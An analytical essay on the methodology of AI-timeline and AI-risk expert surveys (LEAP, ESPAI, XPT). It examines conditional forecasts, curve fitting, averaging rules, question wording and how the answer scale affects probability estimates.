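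Agreement between surveys is no easier to interpret than disagreement. The safety leaders and the Metaculus forecasters both gave 2033 in the same month, but for milestones that a single system might reach years apart. LEAP's definition excludes physical work and allows a much higher cost than the safety leaders' definition. Both differences should make LEAP's date earlier, but it is 17 years later. LEAP's stricter human standard should make the date later, but we can't tell by how much because the two surveys asked different people. Of these comparisons, only HLMI against FAOL is controlled, because random groups from one population answered in the same month.

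### What LEAP's 2050 is conditional on

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the eighth wave of LEAP between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert named 2039 as the year by which there is a 25% chance of AGI, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2065 for a 75% chance.

All three years assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. To remove the assumption, multiply each probability by 0.8:

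| Year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Chance without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so a straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts it at about 2057. A curve that flattens towards the end would put it at about 2056. If "expect" means "think more likely than not", headlines that give 2050 as the date by which experts expect AGI are therefore about seven years too early.

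The result depends a good deal on the 80%. If the median expert had said 90%, the same calculation would give 2053, and 70% would give 2063. Below 50%, there would be no unconditional median before 2100, however early the conditional one. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their unconditional median must be later than 2047.

These are approximations, because medians of different answers don't combine exactly. Take three panelists who think AGI has an 80%, a 100% and a 40% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, they give it a 90%, a 50% and a 20% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, as in LEAP. But the panelists' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 72%, 50% and 8%, so the median is 50% and the unconditional date is still 2050. Other combinations with the same two medians would put the chance by 2050 well below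 40%. The institute could remove the doubt by multiplying each panelist's answers before taking the median.

There is also some doubt about which event the panelists were dating. As in LEAP's first wave, they forecast a vote, though this time the question was whether a majority would agree, not what share would. Someone who expects colleagues to be slow to recognise AGI should therefore give a later year than the one in which they expect it to arrive. The institute's announcement also contains two definitions of AGI. The main text gives the one in the table above, but a footnote defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The footnote makes AGI harder to reach by replacing a professional at the 90th percentile with the best human alive. It also makes AGI easier to reach by dropping the limit on cost and the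 requirement to succeed in every occupation. Panelists presumably answered the main-text version, since the announcement links that one to the vote, but a journalist could quote either.

ESPAI's 2047 is also conditional, though less visibly. The clause about disruption excludes every future in which a catastrophe halts science, and the gamma curves assume that each respondent thinks HLMI will arrive eventually. LEAP's 2050 is close to ESPAI's 2047, but the two dates rest on different conditions. The LEAP date can be converted to an unconditional one because the institute also asked how likely its condition was. The ESPAI team did not ask how likely science is to continue undisturbed, so an unconditional date for HLMI cannot be calculated from its survey.

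## How do curve fitting and averaging produce a single year?

ESPAI respondents typed three numbers for each event and never saw the curves that the analysts made from them.

Some surveys can produce a single year without fitting curves. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes an earlier round of forecasts in which the organisers took the median of the forecasters' median years and got 2030 for machines that beat humans at every cognitive task. The ESPAI team couldn't do this because half its respondents gave probabilities instead of years. The horizons also differed between questions, and "20 years from now" means a different calendar year in each edition. Fitting curves solves these problems but adds assumptions that the respondents never stated.

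### From three answers to a curve

Take again a respondent who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The team assumed that the wait follows a gamma distribution, which has the density

f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k)

at t years. The shape, k, controls how tightly the probability bunches around a typical wait. The scale, θ, stretches the curve along the time axis, and the denominator makes the total probability 100%. Adding up the density from 0 to t gives F(t), the fitted chance that HLMI arrives within t years.

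A computer then looks for the k and θ that bring F closest to the three answers. It needs a definition of "closest", called a loss function. The ESPAI team used squared error:

L = (F(5) − 0.10)² + (F(20) − 0.50)² + (F(50) − 0.90)²

With k = 1 and θ = 28.9 years, the curve passes through the middle answer but gives 16% and 82% where the respondent said 10% and 90%, so L is 0.0094. The best fit, at about k = 1.59 and θ = 15.6 years, gives roughly 9.5%, 50.5% and 89.5%, which reduces L to below 0.0001.

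No gamma curve passes through all three points. Changing θ multiplies every wait by the same factor, so the ratios between the waits depend only on the shape, k. This respondent's 50% wait is 4 times the 10% wait, and the 90% wait is 2.5 times the 50% wait. A shape of about 1.5 gives the first ratio but makes the second 2.6. A shape of about 1.7 gives the second ratio but lowers the first below 4.

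That miss is trivial, but a fitted curve can miss by much more. Someone might think HLMI will probably come soon but could take very long if it doesn't, and answer 10% within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 150. The gamma curve with the smallest squared error matches the first two answers but reaches 90% after only 35 years and is practically at 100% by year 150. The miss at year 150 adds little to the squared error, because a curve can overshoot a 90% answer by at most ten percentage points, which adds at most 0.01 (0.1²). A gamma curve through the 50% and 90% answers would put the chance within 10 years at 38% instead of 10%, and its squared error would be eight times as large.

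Adamczewski found this pattern in the real responses. In the worst fits, the curve always matched the 50% answer and either the 10% or the 90% answer, but missed the other. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski calculated that the fitted odds were 777 times the respondent's odds.

Adamczewski recommends replacing squared error with the log loss,

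L = −Σ [pᵢ log F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − F(tᵢ))],

where pᵢ is the respondent's probability for a wait of tᵢ years. If someone says 90%, this penalty grows without limit as the curve approaches 100%, so the computer has to find a compromise between the three answers. Squared error treats a miss of five points the same everywhere on the scale. But going from 50% to 55% multiplies the odds by 1.2, while going from 94% to 99% multiplies them by 6.3.

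Another remedy is to use a more flexible curve. The generalised gamma distribution has three parameters, but Adamczewski could not make it pass through every set of three points. The reanalysis therefore uses interpolated curves that match every answer exactly. The interpolation algorithm is proprietary, but Adamczewski published the fitted curves so that others can reproduce the results.

The choice of curve hardly affects the combined forecast. Adamczewski tried several families of curves and both loss functions, and the averaged curve barely moved. This may be because most of the individual fits were already acceptable, though Adamczewski admits to not fully understanding why the effect is so small. Averaging also reduces the effect of errors in a minority of the fits. If 15% of the curves were ten percentage points too high in the same year, the average would rise by only 1.5 points.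 Errors can be larger in the years between a person's answers, but they would shift the average much only if many people's curves were off in the same direction.

### Combining the curves

An analyst can combine people's probabilities for a given year, or combine the years in which their curves reach a given probability. The ESPAI team took the mean of the probabilities.

Taking the mean of the years fails because waits have no upper limit. One "never", entered as 100,000,000 years, adds nearly 118,000 years to the mean of 850 answers, and without that stand-in the mean would be infinite. For FAOL, the median wait for a 50% chance was 70 years, but the mean was 784,000 years, about what three "never" answers would produce among the 390 or so people who answered in that format.

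Discarding the largest forecasts makes the mean finite, but the remaining long forecasts can still pull it far above the median. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They treated any forecast above 5,000 years as "never" and left it out of the calculations, which affected 15 people. For a 50% chance of a single system able to do 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, the median wait was 50 years. Fitting gamma curves and taking their median raised this to 56 years, while taking the mean of the forecasts raised it to 106. Leaving out the forecasts above 5,000 years also makes all three figures too low.

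#### The geometric mean of odds

Some forecasters prefer to combine odds. They convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the n odds together, take the nth root and convert the result back to a probability. Adamczewski illustrates the difference with two pairs of forecasts, and the table adds a third pair.

| Forecasts | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
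| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 0% and 10% | 5% | 0% |

If one of two forecasters lowers their estimate from 1% to 0.1%, a tenfold drop, the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities falls by less than half a percentage point, while the geometric mean falls by about two-thirds. The geometric mean's greater sensitivity is an advantage if the extreme forecaster has better information, but a drawback if they are merely overconfident.

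The last row of the table shows why the method fails on ESPAI. A forecast of 0% has odds of zero, so it makes the product zero regardless of the other forecasts. A forecast of 100% has infinite odds and makes the result 100%. If the data contain both, the product is zero times infinity, which is undefined. Many respondents wrote exactly 0% or 100%, and the median answer for FAOL within 10 years was 0%.

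Rounding adds a subtler problem, because a computer can store 10⁻¹⁸ but normally rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1. A curve very close to certainty would therefore override the whole sample, while an equally extreme curve near zero would not.

Analysts can avoid the breakdown by winsorising, which means replacing every value beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself, but the result then depends heavily on that limit. With a floor of 1%, the second pair in the table becomes the same as the first, and the combined forecast more than triples. Adamczewski rejects the method for headline figures but uses it to compare the rules. On the ESPAI data, the mean of probabilities roughly matches the geometric mean of odds after every value below 10% is raised to 10% and every value above 90% is lowered to 90%. Adamczewski considers this an extreme amount of winsorising, especially as people answering in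 the fixed-probabilities format are explicitly asked for their 10% and 90% years.

#### The median

Adamczewski chose the median mainly because it gives the same curve whether one takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. The reanalysis describes this as "probably a theorem" and includes a request for a proof. For an odd number of continuous, rising curves, the proof is short. The median probability in a given year is at least 30% exactly when more than half of the curves have reached 30% by then, which is also exactly when the median year for reaching 30% is that year or earlier. The same argument works for any other probability. With an even number of curves, the median is an average of two middle values, so the two methods can give different curves, but the gap should normally be tiny in a sample of 1,714.

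A median can shift sharply when opinion is split between two extremes. Suppose 51 people give an event a 99% chance and 49 give it 1%. The median is 99% and the mean is 51%. If two people change sides, the median drops to 1%, but the mean drops only to 49%. The FAOL forecasts come close to this pattern, since Adamczewski's charts for 2080 and 2100 show one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%.

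### How much the averaging rule matters

The raw answers in the fixed-years format show the effect of the rule without curve fitting. The last column of the table gives the odds from the mean divided by the odds from the median.

| Event | Years ahead | Median answer | Mean answer | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10 | 10% | 18.3% | 2.0 |
| HLMI | 20 | 30% | 34.7% | 1.2 |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 54.6% | 1.2 |
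| FAOL | 10 | 0% | 6.0% | Infinite |
| FAOL | 20 | 2% | 12.3% | 6.9 |
| FAOL | 50 | 10% | 24.7% | 2.9 |

For HLMI, choosing the median instead of the averaged curve makes little difference near 50%. In one question format, the median answer reaches 50% at 40 years and the team's averaged curve reaches it at 34. In the fixed-probabilities format, the figures are 20 and 17 years. Using the median would therefore delay the 50% date by about three to six years, compared with the 17-year gap between the two formats' averaged curves.

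The early dates are more fragile. The published 10% date for HLMI is 2027, four years after the survey. The median respondent put the 10% point at 2028 in one format and 2033 in the other. The published date is earlier because it is based on a mean. A minority of respondents gave high probabilities for the next few years, and most of the others gave probabilities too close to zero to balance them.

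Late in the century the imbalance reverses, because most people's probabilities are high and a minority of low ones pulls the mean down. The median therefore starts below the mean and later overtakes it, as Adamczewski found for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations in the survey. This makes the median curve steeper, so it suggests more certainty than the mean curve, even though both summarize the same forecasts.

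#### The three published treatments

Adamczewski's main table compares the survey team's two forecasts with a new one that pools the HLMI and FAOL answers.

| Event | Curve | Averaging rule | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma, squared error | Mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma, squared error | Mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, pooled | Flexible | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

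The survey paper by Grace and colleagues gives 2116, not 2110, for a 50% chance of FAOL. Adamczewski also quotes 2116 elsewhere in the reanalysis without explaining the difference. It might come from the code. The original analysis used notebooks whose steps had to be run by hand in an undocumented order, and Adamczewski rewrote everything. Grace and colleagues report that small changes to code and data cleaning had already moved the 2022 survey's HLMI date from 2059 to 2060. The FAOL curve is also so flat that a small change in probability shifts the date by years. It rises by about half a percentage point a year between 2051 and 2110, so the six-year gap corresponds to at most about three points.

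The year 2843 is even less reliable. An average can't reach 80% while a large enough minority of curves stays near zero, so the date depends on how slowly the most sceptical respondents' gamma curves rise over the next eight centuries.

The pooled forecast differs from the other two in its event, curves and averaging rule, so the table doesn't isolate any one effect, but a rough calculation can partly separate them. If Adamczewski had pooled the answers with equal weight but kept the mean, the new curve would lie halfway between the HLMI and FAOL curves in every year. Drawing straight lines between the published points puts its 50% date at about 2080, and curves that flatten over time would make it somewhat earlier. That is close to the 2073 Adamczewski got with the median, so most of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from pooling rather than the averaging rule.

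The averaging rule matters more at 80%. The other two curves reach 80% in 2110 and 2843, so a curve halfway between them must reach it between those years. The pooled median reaches it in 2103, earlier than both. Pooling alone can't produce a date earlier than both, and the choice of curve family has little effect, so the early date must come from taking the median.

AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends the new analysis to anyone interested in these trade-offs. Adamczewski also released the code as *espai*, under the username tadamcz. It offers 11 ways to fit the answers, using either one of three standard curve families with one of three loss functions, or one of two flexible families. With five averaging rules, there are 55 combinations for each event and question format, although the mean of years and the unadjusted geometric mean of odds give no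 usable result on these data.

### Why the confidence band is so narrow

The band around ESPAI's published curve covers only sampling error, and simple arithmetic shows why it has to be narrow. For a given year, the standard error of a mean probability is approximately

σ / √n,

where n is the number of respondents and σ is the standard deviation of their probabilities. Since no one can go below 0% or above 100%, σ can be at most 50 percentage points, which happens when half of the respondents say 0% and the other half 100%. With 1,714 respondents, the standard error is then 50 / 41.4, or 1.2 points, and a 95% band extends 2.4 points to either side. Even total disagreement would thus produce a band less than five points wide.

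Adamczewski's chart instead shades the middle half of the individual curves, which gives the range of 1% to 60% for automation by 2048 and 25% to 100% by 2103. A band containing 95% of the curves would cover nearly the whole chart.

The spread is about as wide when everyone answers the same question. Among people who gave a probability for HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%, a range that differences in question wording can't explain. Some of the spread in the pooled data might still come from the questionnaire, because those data mix two events and two formats. Adamczewski concedes that purists could call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided.

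A commenter on *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a 2025 post about the reanalysis, wrote that people who are 100% sure of automation by 2103 don't seem to be real experts. But the survey didn't ask for a probability for 2103, so many of the 100% values come from extending a fitted curve and rounding the result. The respondent in the first example, who gave a 90% chance within 50 years, has a fitted chance of 98% by 2103, and someone slightly more confident would appear in the chart as 100%. Some respondents did write 100% for earlier years, which is hard to defend.

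### Should HLMI and FAOL be pooled?

Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of the same one. Publishing two dates lets readers pick the one that suits them, which a single combined figure would prevent. A brief check of citations suggested that writers strongly favour the HLMI date. Adamczewski adds that the survey team already combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, which also give very different dates, so anyone who objects in principle to mixing wordings should object to that too.

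Combining the formats is a weak comparison for pooling HLMI and FAOL. Both formats concern the same event, so combining them doesn't change what is being estimated. If respondents took HLMI and FAOL to be different events, the pooled year of 2073 is not a forecast of either.

Pooling also requires choosing weights. Far more people answered the HLMI question, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal influence. Counting each respondent once would have given HLMI 69% of the weight and made the combined date earlier. Equal weighting is a natural choice, but its result depends on how many wordings the survey used, and a third could have changed the date again.

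According to AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the team asks similar questions in several ways to find out whether seemingly unimportant changes affect the answers, and it highlights the effect when it reports the results. This is a reason to keep the HLMI and FAOL results separate, because a reader who sees only 2073, the year from the pooled curve, can't tell that the two differ.

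Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement and wants the separate results to remain available. Pooling is easiest to defend as a way to summarise the survey when the HLMI and FAOL curves appear beside the pooled one. Pooling alone won't prevent selective reading. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* took its title from the pooled result. The pooled 20% date supports that title, since it is 2048 instead of the 2031 published for HLMI, but the pooled 80% date, 2103, is seven years earlier than the HLMI date.

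## How do the wording and the answer scale change the probability of catastrophe?

ESPAI's 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction comes from one of four similar questions in the 2023 edition. That question asked about five long-run outcomes. Near the end of the survey, each respondent also answered one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random.

| Outcome | Cause | Time limit | Answers | Median |
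|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | HLMI, assuming it will exist | None | 2,704 | 5% |
| Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% |
| The same | Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 661 | 10% |
| The same | Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% |

Grace and colleagues had asked the first three questions in 2022 and got the same medians. AI Impacts therefore describes its finding of at least a 5% chance as robust across question variants. That is fair for the wording, since the median stayed between 5% and 10% in every version, although the pattern within that range is odd.

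Extinction caused by loss of control over AI is also extinction caused by AI advances, so the probability in the third question can't be higher than the probability in the second. Yet the median answer to the third question was twice as high. Adding the 100-year limit should have lowered the answer or left it unchanged, and the median stayed at 5%. Respondents may think nearly all the danger falls within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

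The "extremely bad" question also had a median of 5%, and its mean was the lowest of the four. It should have produced the highest figure, because it assumes that HLMI arrives and includes disasters that fall short of extinction or disempowerment. The format might explain the low result. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so they could raise the figure for the worst one only by lowering another. On the extinction questions, they gave a probability without having to say what else might happen.

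Grace and colleagues suggest that, because the medians are similar, most of the probability respondents gave to "extremely bad" outcomes is for extinction or disempowerment. The inference is weak, because 5% is a convenient answer for anything bad and unlikely. AI Impacts has since acknowledged that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other dangers in their comments, and AI researchers often seem more worried about those dangers. Writers who report "a 5% chance of extinction" are therefore describing a narrower event than the one respondents judged.

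The XPT organisers used a much stricter definition, under which humanity is extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survive. Vasco Grilo, in a comment on *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), calculated that this requires the death of 99.99994% of the population. Grilo suspects that many forecasters pictured the loss of 99% or 99.99%, which is probably far more likely. If so, the XPT figures are too high for extinction as defined. They also leave out disempowerment, so comparing them with ESPAI's 5% means comparing different events as well as different respondents.

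### Why a narrower cause got a higher number

The 10% median is unlikely to be due to chance. The mean was also higher, at 19.4% against 16.2%, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors, and the 2022 answers differed in the same direction. But the doubling of the median exaggerates the effect, because answers cluster on round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. In the loss-of-control group, 51.4% of the 661 respondents answered 10% or more. If ten of them had answered 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%.

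Extra detail can make an event seem more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people read about Linda, who had taken part in antinuclear demonstrations. Most then ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. "Loss of control leads to extinction" may likewise seem more likely than "AI leads to extinction" because it tells a more complete story.

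A related effect is called unpacking. The phrase "future AI advances" covers loss of control, engineered diseases, automated warfare and much else, but respondents have to think of these themselves and may forget some or give them too little weight. Naming one route to disaster in the question makes it hard to overlook, and respondents can end up giving that route a higher probability than disaster from AI advances in general.

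*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) offers a different explanation for conjunction errors, which it tests on students' judgements of weather such as "cold" and "cold and windy". It proposes that people reason correctly but with random noise. In its model, a person estimates a probability by recalling instances and misreads each one with probability d. If the estimate without noise would be p, the average answer is

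p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = p + d(1 − 2p).

The noise pulls every answer towards 50%, and one person can easily rate "cold and windy" above "cold" by accident. The ESPAI result is harder to explain this way, because the broader cause still gets the higher average if the noise level d is the same for both questions, and groups of 661 and 1,321 are large enough for most accidents to cancel out. The loss-of-control question would have to be noisier than the other one, which it might be, since it is longer and harder to parse.

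Some respondents may also have misread the question. It asks for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction", and a hurried reader could assume the inability and estimate only the chance that it leads to catastrophe. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that people lose control of AI, and a 50% chance of extinction or disempowerment if they do, the right answer is 10%, but the misreading would lead them to write 50%. If only some respondents misread the question, the answers would also be more spread out. The middle half of the answers did span 29 percentage points, compared with 19 for the broader question, but this is only weak evidence of misreading because higher answers tend to be more spread out anyway.

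The survey can't separate these explanations, but a new one could ask a random group for both the chance of losing control and the chance of extinction if that happens, then multiply each person's two answers. If the misreading is common, the products should be well below the answers to the present question. Another group could read a list of several routes to extinction before giving one overall probability. Unpacking should raise that probability, while the misreading would not affect it.

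#### Twenty-four risks at once

Asking about many dangers separately can produce a much larger total than anyone would give in reply to a single question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. The study's 272 experts considered 24 risks from AI. Even assuming that society takes pragmatic measures against these risks, the experts judged each one more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes, and five of them more than 10% likely.

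If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least

1 − 0.90⁵ × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 78%.

The risks are surely not independent. Their individual chances add up to more than 145%, so some of the catastrophes must overlap, and if they overlapped almost completely, the chance of at least one could be little more than 10%. The word "catastrophic" probably also covers milder outcomes here than in the XPT, since the five leading risks include "inequality & unemployment". So nobody should quote 78% as the experts' view. But the calculation shows how much a long list could inflate a total if respondents give each item a few percent because the question draws attention to it. To measure the inflation, researchers would have to ask a comparable group for the chance of any AI catastrophe, under the same definition.

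### Severity, date and condition

Changing the event being forecast has a much larger effect than the rewording in ESPAI. The ninth wave of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included two thresholds for harm. The lower one is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The higher one, which the institute usually uses to define a catastrophe, is AI killing more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people) within five years.

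Panelists gave separate forecasts of the catastrophe assuming slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. The table shows how the median expert's answer changes when one feature of the question changes. The odds ratio is the odds for the first version of the question divided by the odds for the second.

| Feature that changes | First version | Second version | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity, by 2050 (second version: rapid progress) | Smaller event, 62% | Catastrophe, 5% | 31 |
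| Severity, by 2050 (second version: slow progress) | Smaller event, 62% | Catastrophe, 1% | 162 |
| Date, rapid progress | By 2100, 10% | By 2030, 1% | 11 |
| Date, slow progress | By 2100, 2% | By 2030, 0.08% | 25 |
| Condition, by 2100 | Rapid progress, 10% | Slow progress, 2% | 5.4 |
| Condition, by 2030 | Rapid progress, 1% | Slow progress, 0.08% | 13 |

By comparison, the move from 5% to 10% in ESPAI corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.1. The two rows on severity are approximate because panelists did not have to assume either scenario when they judged the smaller event.

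These forecasts can be consistent with each other because they cover different events and periods. A disaster that kills 50 people should be far more likely than one that kills 800 million, and either is more likely over a longer period. A headline such as "experts expect an AI disaster by 2050" could accurately describe the 62% while leading readers to imagine the larger catastrophe. A sufficiently expensive cyberattack would count as the smaller disaster even if nobody died. Panelists most often expected the smaller disaster to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

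Experts gave even odds that the smaller event would happen by 2035, assuming it happens at all. If "at all" means by the end of 2050, which has a 62% chance, then the chance of it happening by 2035 is 0.62 × 0.5, or 31%.

Reporters will find it tempting to quote the 10% for catastrophe by 2100, but it applies only to a world of rapid progress. An overall figure requires a probability for each scenario. The 23% for rapid progress from LEAP's first wave can't supply one, because it is a predicted share of votes. Suppose a panelist gives rapid, moderate and slow progress chances of 20%, 50% and 30%, and puts the risk at 10%, 5% and 2% respectively. The overall risk is then

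0.2 × 10% + 0.5 × 5% + 0.3 × 2% = 5.1%.

Another panelist could agree about the danger in each scenario and still reach 8% by expecting faster progress.

The institute also asked about a catastrophe on the same scale from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert put the probability at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for a catastrophe related to AI. The institute calculated each person's ratio of AI risk to total risk, and the median ratio was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Dividing the 2% AI risk under slow progress by 30% suggests a total risk of roughly 7%. The risk unrelated to AI would then be about 5% in both scenarios, although dividing medians gives only an approximate result.

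How panelists decided what counts as AI-related is less clear. Those who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, so a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial on their own. If a state fights a nuclear war after a false alarm from an automated warning system, the first group would presumably count the war as an AI catastrophe, while the second might count it as a nuclear one. Two people could therefore agree on what will happen and still give different probabilities for an AI catastrophe.

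Extinction is more severe than catastrophe, and forecasters disagree about how much less likely it is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians from the XPT for all causes by 2100. Experts put catastrophe at 20% and extinction at 6%, and superforecasters put them at 9% and 1%. The experts' odds for extinction were about a quarter of their odds for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' were about a tenth, so there is no standard factor for converting a forecast of one into a forecast of the other.

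### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The largest effect in any of these surveys came from changing the answer scale. The XPT organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. In a follow-up, according to the full report on the tournament, people from the same sample saw ten reference probabilities and then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The reference probabilities included the chance that a coin lands on tails (1 in 2), the lifetime chance of being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes US president (1 in 10 million).

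| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as "1 in X" | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | About 790,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | About 610,000 |

(Some later accounts attach the 1 in 30 million to extinction from any cause, but it is the figure for AI alone.)

The change of nearly six orders of magnitude is far larger than any other effect of wording. These people can't have had a settled probability of extinction that they reported in two notations. AI's share of the total risk changed much less: it was about 40% when people answered in percentages and about 50% in the second format. The public seems to have had a fairly stable idea of how dangerous AI is compared with everything else, but almost no idea what probability to give either.

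The follow-up doesn't show which feature caused the drop, because it introduced the examples and the new answer format together. Participants had also already answered in percentages, and may have taken the second request as a hint to reconsider. One commenter on the institute's announcement argued that percentages make people think of the range from 1 to 99, while "1 in X" reminds them of lotteries. Another expected the examples to matter more than the notation and proposed testing this with two groups. One would see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and the other would see common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a die landing on five. The first group should give lower answers if the examples caused the drop, and the second group should if the notation did.

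Confusion about the "1 in X" format may be a third cause. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against using it to compare risks, because readers may assume that a bigger denominator means a bigger risk and think that 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. A worried participant who made this mistake would have typed a huge X. But the mistake would have to be very common among college graduates to explain much of the drop, because a median shifts only when a large share of the group answers differently.

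The experiment also gives no reason to prefer the lower figures. A list that includes lightning deaths and future presidents encourages people to place extinction among nearly impossible events, just as a box for a percentage encourages them to write a whole number. Answers can also differ widely between surveys that both use percentages. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) mentions an earlier survey in which the US public gave a median of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, while the most common answer was about 1%. The XPT's graduates had given 2%. The gap between 15% and 2% is an odds ratio of nearly 9, though it isn't purely an effect of the questionnaire, because the two samples differed.

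### Whether researchers would do the same

All four ESPAI questions use percentages, so agreement among their results can't show whether the scale affects the answers. Grace and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2024, writing that a similar effect "might apply at some scale" to AI researchers, though expertise and training in quantitative work might reduce it.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, later gave several reasons in the AI Impacts FAQ to doubt that "5%" stands for a minuscule chance. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% and who feels obliged to enter a whole number should enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Many respondents also answered 10%, 50% or more. If "5%" stands for a minuscule chance, then either those higher answers are confused too, or there is a strange gap in the distribution between the people who mean what they write and the people who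 don't.

This is a good argument against simple rounding, but the XPT's graduates are a counterexample. Their median was exactly 5% when they answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million in the follow-up, where they answered in odds, so people willing to call extinction almost impossible had still answered 5%. Noise could explain this, because in the noise model with d = 5%, a person whose noiseless estimate is 1 in 15 million will give an average answer of 5.0%. But the model doesn't explain why the noise should disappear when people write odds, so it is at best a partial explanation.

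Grace's strongest evidence is that people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the effects of very advanced AI gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's. If examples of rare events reliably lowered estimates, this group should have given lower ones, since its members have had time to come across such examples. But this comparison isn't an experiment, and people who find the danger plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it. That would raise the group's average and could hide a drop in the estimates of its other members.

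The respondents who had thought least about the matter, discussing it a few times at most, gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. AI Impacts uses this to show that the headline figure was not produced by worried researchers taking part at a higher rate, and it is good evidence for that. It is less reassuring about the answer scale, because a group with no considered view would also give a median of 5% if people write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

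Grace adds that, as far as she knew, the effect had been observed only once, and that even if it is real, the answers people give after seeing lightning statistics may be no more reliable than the usual ones. Both points are right, and nobody appears to have published a replication since. The size of the effect among researchers is therefore unknown, and it may not be small.

The same uncertainty applies to the XPT's own participants. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to be weaker in the tournament, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% supports this a little, since it shows that many of them were willing to give answers below 1%. A critic replied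 that a weaker effect could still be large. If answering in odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, their medians for extinction from AI would be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000. Both groups would then rate it about as likely as death by lightning, and their well-known disagreement would almost vanish.

ESPAI's 5% changes little when the question is reworded, but nobody has yet tested whether a different answer scale would change it.

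### Scales for very small probabilities

Before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that a tournament won't get the data it needs if its response options are too coarse for people to express differences between very small chances. They proposed using simulated worlds to train forecasters to judge probabilities below 1%.

Some evidence from ordinary forecasting supports finer scales. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) examined a large geopolitical tournament. Its co-author Jeffrey Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that forecasters could consistently distinguish between probabilities in almost every context the team studied, and that the gains in accuracy were especially large for very rare events such as mass atrocities. Limiting people to a few categories lost information, above all from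 the best forecasters. These results support letting respondents enter decimals, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone can tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million, because checking forecasts that small would take an enormous number of questions.

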